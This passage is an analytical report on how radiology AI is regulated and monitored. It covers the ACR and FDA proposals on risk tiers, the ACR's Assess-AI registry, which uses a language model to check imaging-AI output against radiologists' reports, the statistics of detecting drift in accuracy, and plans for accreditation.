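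The ACR addressed such tools at the FDA's advisory committee meeting in November 2024 and in its letter of January 2025. It proposed sorting generative AI into three tiers of risk:

- The lowest tier would hold workflow tools that raise few concerns about safety or effectiveness.
- The middle tier would hold drafts that a qualified end user must review, and can correct, before they influence care.
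- The highest tier would hold outputs that influence care directly, with "minimal, nominal, or no" review by a qualified end user.

The ACR's example was software that drafts a radiology report from a scan. A radiologist who looks at the images and corrects and approves the draft can remove part of the risk. The ACR considered the risk "exponentially higher" if the report goes straight to the patient and the referring doctor. Most of these readers cannot tell when the software has missed a finding or reported one that is not there.

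If a radiologist's review is only nominal, such as signing 100 drafts an hour without really looking at the scans, the product moves from the middle tier to the highest one, even though neither the software nor its label has changed. The FDA cannot know whether this will happen when it reviews the device. The ACR suggested tracking the differences between drafts and final reports, which would help, but the results could be hard to interpret. If radiologists at one hospital change almost nothing, the drafts may be excellent or the radiologists may have stopped checking. Somebody would have to reread a sample of the scans to find out.

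The ACR also wanted companies to document the origins and training data of the product's foundation model. It asked for measurements of how often the software hallucinates and how consistent its answers are in similar cases, because a generative model can produce different text each time.

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 took a related approach. It placed each generative AI function on two axes, as Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains. One axis is what the function does:

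1. It gives information without directing anyone to act.
2. It directs someone towards an action.
3. It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts fully autonomously.

The other axis is how much harm could result if somebody relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), written by a consultancy that had lobbied for some of the FDA paper's ideas, gives several of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain carries a lot, though both are only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is ranked as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

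The ACR's tiers would put both of those autonomous uses in the top tier, because nobody qualified reviews either of them. The ACR did say that clinical impact should count, but its tiers depend mostly on review. The FDA's grid is better at separating a mistake that leads to a needless course of antibiotics from one that could cause a fatal bleed. But the value of "supervision" in the grid depends on how good the supervisor is, so the ACR's insistence on qualifications adds something. The FDA came close to making the same point about patients. It suggested that software for patients might rank higher for consequences because patients cannot check the output, and that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive output less directive.

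The FDA suggested testing these devices with a "competency-based" approach, loosely modelled on how clinicians qualify. A company would first run the finished product through benchmarks, including one on communication that covers automation bias. It would then confirm the results with clinical evidence, perhaps by running the software in a hospital with its outputs hidden from the people providing care or, for some products, by doing a prospective study. The FDA also considered different comparisons for different uses. In a passage quoted by Digital Health Insights, the paper distinguishes the performance of "a human-AI team" from that of a device working autonomously. If the FDA adopted the team comparison for draft reports, it would test the radiologist's review as well as the draft, whereas the standalone testing the ACR prefers leaves out the review.

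The ACR had asked for mandatory documentation of foundation models, but the FDA suggested a voluntary file in which developers could give it confidential information. The FDA's approaches are all tentative, and its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page leaves open whether it has the legal authority for them.

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two axes in principle and called for clinician oversight to be central to the rules' design. The ACR replied on 19 October 2026, urging the FDA to use "contextual risk controls and clinical monitoring", in the words of Targeted News Service. This fits the ACR's earlier view that a device's risk depends on who uses it and how.

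### Self-interest and scarcity

One could object that radiologists are defending their own work, because a rule that a qualified physician must review every output keeps them employed even if the software becomes more accurate than they are. The exception in the 2020 letter fits this explanation well, since software that finds osteoporosis in a trauma scan adds a service, while software that reports normal scans takes readings away from radiologists. But the exception also makes sense on safety grounds, so it does not show which motive mattered more.

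Some of the ACR's positions are harder to explain by self-interest. It accepts other imaging physicians as qualified users, and it wants to drop reader studies, which would bring more AI to market. The RSNA's signature on the 2020 letter is weak evidence of impartiality, since many of its members are radiologists too. The FDA's view counts for more because the agency doesn't stand to lose image-reading work to AI, and it also treated bypassing human review as a reason to expect more of a device.

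Evidence could, at least on paper, have persuaded the ACR to accept autonomous AI under its 2020 letter, because software could in principle prove as safe and effective as a physician. The rule in its 2025 letter is less open. If the person interpreting the output must always be able to do the job without the software, no level of accuracy would allow the software to work alone. The ACR did not quite go that far, since it also asked the FDA in that letter to address how companies should manage the risks of autonomous AI. Its position would be more convincing if it named the error rate and the kind of study that would be enough for a particular use, such as reporting normal chest X-rays.

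The ACR's rule also has a drawback where radiologists are scarce. The ACR compares software working alone with a radiologist reading the scan promptly, but some patients will wait days for a reading or get one from a doctor with little training in imaging. Hospitals can send scans to radiologists elsewhere, which helps if radiologists are unevenly spread but not if there are too few overall. Triage software can move urgent scans forward, though somebody still has to read the rest. For a patient whose scan would otherwise wait a week, software that misses slightly more than a radiologist could still be the safer choice, provided someone has measured how much more it misses at that hospital.

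## How should imaging AI be monitored once hospitals use it?

Hospitals in the United States mostly have to find out for themselves how well a cleared AI product works at their own sites. Keith Dreyer explained in an American College of Radiology article that the FDA had not developed surveillance of these algorithms after sale, so radiologists had to determine the algorithms' accuracy themselves.

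### Why accuracy changes after clearance

A locked algorithm can become less accurate when the images it receives change. Christoph Wald, one of the ACR's leaders on AI, said in Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms* that radiology departments keep replacing scanners and altering protocols, so the technology doesn't perform the same over time. A hospital may also start scanning quite different patients after it takes over another hospital or opens a clinic.

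Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, add that a disease is often rarer at a hospital than in the data behind the FDA's clearance. When it is, a smaller share of the software's alerts are right, even if the software is as good as advertised. A hypothetical product might find 90% of brain bleeds and wrongly flag 5% of scans without one. If 200 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, it raises 180 true alerts and 40 false ones, so 82% of its alerts are right. If only 50 show a bleed, it raises 45 true alerts and about 48 false ones, so fewer than half are right. AI Central, the American College of Radiology's product catalogue, now has a calculator that lets a practice estimate this effect before buying.

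It is less clear how often accuracy drops enough to matter. Coombs and her co-authors, two of whom work for the ACR, cite published studies in which performance varied between sites and groups of patients. But their example of a scanner upgrade that makes an algorithm agree less often with radiologists is hypothetical, and the ACR's December 2025 letter to the FDA on monitoring included no measurements from the ACR's registry. Many independent tests can't answer the question because they cover one place for a short time. For example, *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a brain-bleed detector on three months of scans from a single scanner at one Danish hospital. A study like that can show the hospital whether to trust the product now, but not whether its accuracy will last or how it compares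 with accuracy elsewhere.

The FDA collects reports of harm and malfunction in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In February 2026 the American College of Radiology called it inadequate for radiology AI because it relies on someone filing a report. A radiologist who disagrees with the software writes the correct finding and moves on without reporting the error. This is reasonable because each miss looks ordinary on its own, even when the software's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%. The ACR wanted a separate channel for hospitals and registries to report performance problems directly to the FDA.

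In its January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI devices, the FDA only encouraged companies to monitor their products. The American College of Radiology (ACR) complained that the draft was unclear about mechanisms such as periodic reports and outside audits. The ACR wanted the guidance to cover third-party registries, results that would automatically prompt further analysis, and ways of telling users that accuracy had drifted. It also wanted FDA reviewers to see, before clearing a product, how the company would help hospitals test it on their own patients.

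### Testing, triggers and responses

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The American College of Radiology answered on 1 December with its fullest account of what a hospital should do.

Monitoring begins with testing before full use. The ACR described a process that some institutions complete in about three to six months. They first run the software in a sandbox, separate from patient care, on cases where they already know the right answer. If it does well, they run a limited trial on current patients. They release the software to all users only if it is accurate and users have a good experience with it. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) proposes a similar sequence but adds a separate phase for assessing the tool's value, which is sensible because software can be accurate without affecting patients' care.

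Once the software is in full use, the ACR would have hospitals track several kinds of measurement:

- Accuracy, including sensitivity, the share of alerts that are correct, and the rate of missed critical findings.
- Agreement between the software and radiologists' final reports, and how often users override it.
- Error rates in different groups of patients.
- Effects on the department, such as how long reports take and how many patients it recalls.
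- Technical reliability, including uptime, processing time and scans that never reached the software.

Hospitals can easily overlook scans that never reach the software. If someone renames a CT protocol and the hospital's system stops sending those scans to the triage software, the software's measured accuracy will not fall, but patients with brain bleeds will wait longer.

The ACR suggested tolerating fewer misses when a finding is critical, and fewer false alarms when a radiologist must verify many results and that work could delay care.

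A hospital should retest the software if it breaches a performance threshold, takes longer than the contract allows or produces no output. New scanners, new clinical software and changes in imaging protocols or the patient population are also reasons to retest. If accuracy has declined, the hospital can notify the vendor and audit a targeted set of cases to find the cause. If patients are at risk, it can temporarily return to an earlier version or suspend access. It should check the repaired software for a while before fully restoring it.

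The ACR left the thresholds to each hospital's governance group. That is reasonable, because an error rate that is acceptable for estimating bone age would be too high for detecting brain bleeds. But the best argument for a registry is that many hospitals have too few cases to tell whether they have crossed a threshold.

### How Assess-AI works

The ACR introduced Assess-AI in late 2024. Its Data Science Institute published a technical description in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* in 2026, which the American College of Radiology (2026) summarized in a press release. Together with the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* and the December letter, it gives a fairly complete picture of how a case passes through the registry:

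1. The hospital installs ACR Connect, software that runs on its own server or private cloud and links to its imaging and reporting systems.
2. For each scan, ACR Connect gathers the AI's output, the radiologist's final report, basic patient demographics, and details such as the scanner and software version. The registry does not collect the images.
3. The hospital removes identifying information, apart from the study date, and can preview the data before sending it. The hospital, and not the ACR, is responsible for getting this right.
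4. The registry converts different vendors' outputs to a common format. It then sends the report text to a commercial large language model with a question such as whether the radiologist reports a brain bleed.
5. The registry compares the model's answer with the imaging AI's output and records whether they agree.
6. The hospital sees its agreement rate over time, next to national figures and those of similar facilities. It can break the results down by scanner or software version.
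7. For cases of disagreement, staff can use a local tool called Forensics to look up the original scan, report and AI output and decide which was wrong.

The ACR calls the language model's answer a "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has labelled the case and the model may misread the report. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues also used a language model to monitor a brain-bleed detector (*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, 2025).

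National figures may combine several vendors' products for the same task. A hospital that falls below the national rate therefore has to find out whether the cause is an unusual patient population, a badly configured scanner or a worse product than other hospitals use.

The December letter reported 2,321 facilities on ACR Connect but gave no number for Assess-AI. Hospitals also use ACR Connect to take part in the ACR's other registries, including those on radiation dose and mammography, so many of the 2,321 may send no AI data. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported 965 facilities in ARCH-AI, the ACR's recognition programme, but they have to contribute to Assess-AI only if feasible, so that figure doesn't show how many take part either. Without an enrolment figure for Assess-AI, broken down by product, nobody outside the ACR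 can judge how reliable the registry's national comparisons are.

### Fifty brain bleeds

In an invented example, a hospital scans 1,000 heads a year, and 50 of the scans show a bleed. Its AI finds 45 of them, a sensitivity of 90%, give or take about 8 percentage points. The next year, after a scanner upgrade, it finds 40 of 50. Sensitivity seems to have fallen to 80%, but a gap of that size can easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 80%, the hospital would need about 200 bleeds from before the upgrade and 200 from after it, which means four years of scans from each period.

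Pooling results across hospitals helps a lot if the manufacturer has released a worse version to everyone. Ten hospitals like this one see 500 bleeds a year, which reduces the margin of error to less than 3 points. Pooling helps less if only one hospital has changed, because the other nine cannot add to its 50 bleeds, though they do provide a firmer benchmark. If the national figure is a well-established 90%, the hospital should expect 5 misses a year and might investigate at 10. This rule would raise a false alarm about one year in 40 and catch a real fall to 80% slightly more than half the time. The hospital could therefore still spend a year or two using software that misses twice as many bleeds as before.

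There is a worse problem with the yardstick. Assess-AI measures the software against radiologists' reports, and radiologists miss bleeds too. If a radiologist misses one of the five bleeds that the AI missed, the report and the AI agree that the scan is normal. The registry then counts 49 bleeds, of which the AI found 45. The same 50 patients and the same software can produce several different results:

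| What the radiologist does | What the registry shows | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Finds all 50 bleeds | AI found 45 of 50 | 90% |
| Misses one that the AI also missed | AI found 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Misses one that the AI found | AI found 44 of 49, plus one apparent false alarm | 90% |
| Misses all five that the AI missed | AI found 45 of 45 | 100% |

In the last row, the radiologist has stopped looking beyond the AI's alerts, and the software gets a perfect score. This extreme is unlikely, but milder versions are possible whenever radiologists see the AI's output before they write the report. For example, *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a study from Mass General Brigham, evaluated an FDA-cleared nodule detector on 650 scans, and the 18 radiologists who reported those scans had full access to its results while writing. High agreement between radiologists and the AI is as ambiguous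 in that setting as it is for AI-drafted reports.

Errors by the language model tend to make the AI look worse than it is. If the model wrongly reads a bleed into 1% of the 950 normal reports, the registry gains about 10 bleeds that don't exist. The AI will have flagged almost none of them, so its apparent sensitivity drops from 90% to about 75%. Staff can correct this with Forensics because all of these cases show up as disagreements. Bleeds that both the AI and the radiologist missed don't show up there, so someone has to look for them by rereading a sample of the scans on which the two agreed, or by checking what later happened to the patients. The ACR plans to link the registry to health records, which would help with checking patient outcomes.

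### Monitoring in exchange for reader studies

Since at least March 2025, the American College of Radiology (ACR) has proposed that the FDA accept less evidence before imaging AI is sold in exchange for monitoring afterwards. That month, it told the White House that monitoring could allow "pre-market regulatory flexibility" for some devices. In its April letter to the FDA, the ACR specified reader studies as the evidence to drop.

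Monitoring and reader studies measure different things. Assess-AI can show that software has started to disagree with radiologists at one hospital since a scanner upgrade, which no study before sale could have shown. But it doesn't show whether those radiologists find more bleeds than they would have without the software. Reader studies test that, although under artificial conditions and before anyone knows how the product will perform in ordinary use. Monitoring also detects problems only after patients have been exposed to them. The case for relying on monitoring would be stronger if the registry directly measured how much the software helps radiologists. For example, hospitals could hide the AI's output on a random share of non-urgent scans until the radiologist had written a first report.

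The American College of Radiology (ACR) came to favor stricter monitoring requirements within a few months. In October 2025 it described registries as a "nonregulatory" means of monitoring and asked the government to recognize them. In December it asked the FDA to count registry participation towards the surveillance that manufacturers had committed to. In its February 2026 comments on Harrison.ai's petition, the ACR proposed making participation compulsory for exempted devices. Manufacturers would have to show that their product could send data in the format of a qualified national registry, and they could sell it only to sites that had contracted to take part for as long as they used the device.

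This would have dealt with an obvious weakness of a voluntary registry: the hospitals most likely to join are those already watching their software carefully. But it might have been premature, because the petition covered devices that detect and diagnose many kinds of lesions. The 12 uses that the ACR listed for Assess-AI in its 2026 press release include brain bleeds, collapsed lungs, breast density and bone age, but not lung nodules or breast cancer. Those are harder to add because radiology reports often lack the information needed to check the AI. If the AI marks six nodules and the report mentions "several small nodules", the report doesn't show which marks the radiologist accepted. A mammogram report also can't confirm cancer as a biopsy can. The FDA denied the petition, so the requirement never took effect.

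### Who would pay, and who would run the registry?

Assess-AI is fairly cheap. According to its FAQs, fees run from $1,500 for the smallest organizations to $12,500 for those with more than 55 radiologists and more than 55 imaging locations, plus $500 for those new to the ACR's registries. Reviewing disagreements also takes time. The invented hospital would have about 63 disagreements a year, counting missed bleeds, false alarms and the language model's mistakes. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about ten hours, which most departments could manage for one product.

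The larger costs come from setting up data connections, running months of acceptance tests for each product, and repeating some of that work after upgrades. Insurers do not pay separately for any of this work. In October 2025, the American College of Radiology asked for Medicare payments to cover monitoring, training and governance. It wanted new money for clinicians' work with AI because Medicare's physician fee schedule has a fixed budget, so paying for one service reduces payments for others. It also asked the health department to confirm that sending data to a registry counts as "healthcare operations" under the privacy law HIPAA, since some hospitals fear they need extra authorization.

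Small practices are in the most difficult position. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) finds that community hospitals lack the funding, physics support and standardized protocols of academic centres, and have few practical tools for checking AI after they install it. Small practices also see the fewest cases, so they have the most to gain from pooled data. A compulsory registry without payment would prevent some of them from buying exempted products, but many would probably go unmonitored if the registry were voluntary.

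Manufacturers could do much of the monitoring instead. They know which version each customer is running, and they can combine data from all their customers without charging each hospital a fee. The ACR accepted that many already monitor their products as part of their quality systems, but replied that their methods are not standardized and that an outside body should be able to assess the results or receive the data. That argument is reasonable, because a manufacturer has an interest in favourable results and usually cannot compare its product with a competitor's. But it supports independent checking in general more than it supports any particular registry.

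The ACR asked for a "trusted" and "independent" registry and gave Assess-AI as an example. Assess-AI is independent of manufacturers but not of radiologists, who pay for it through their practices and whose reports serve as the standard of truth. The ACR would also collect more fees if the FDA made participation compulsory. These conflicts don't make the proposal a bad one, and the ACR did ask for public summaries of monitoring results. But it did not say who would decide which registries qualify, or by what criteria. The FDA could remove much of the conflict by publishing a data format and a set of requirements that any registry could meet, including regular rereading of scans on which the AI and the radiologist agreed.

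### Standards for hospitals

The ACR's Council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The version put to the Council, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, advises each practice to form a governance group, keep an inventory of its AI, and agree on acceptable performance before testing a product on local data. After testing, the practice should monitor the product continuously, log when users accept or override its results, and compare itself with other practices through a registry such as Assess-AI. It should also decide in advance who has the authority to switch a product off.

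The document allows one person in a small practice to fill several roles, and a vendor or regional group to supply some of the expertise. It also states that practices and users are ultimately responsible, and liable, for care that involves AI. It describes itself as educational and not as a legal standard of care, but notes that a concurring opinion in an Arizona case found such guidelines useful in deciding what a doctor owed a patient. A practice that ignores the document might therefore have to justify that decision in court.

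Accreditation would add an outside check. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* reported in December 2026 that the ACR would start with 10 pilot sites in early 2027. The programme will assess governance, security, technical integration, local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring, and will cover some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a device. Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* reported that the ACR expected accreditation to replace ARCH-AI, which relies on practices' own attestations.

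Accreditation could make monitoring compulsory even if the FDA never requires manufacturers to do it. The ACR already accredits facilities for mammography and advanced imaging under mandatory federal programmes. In its March 2025 letter to the White House, it suggested that bodies recognized by the FDA or Medicare could accredit facilities for AI in the same way.
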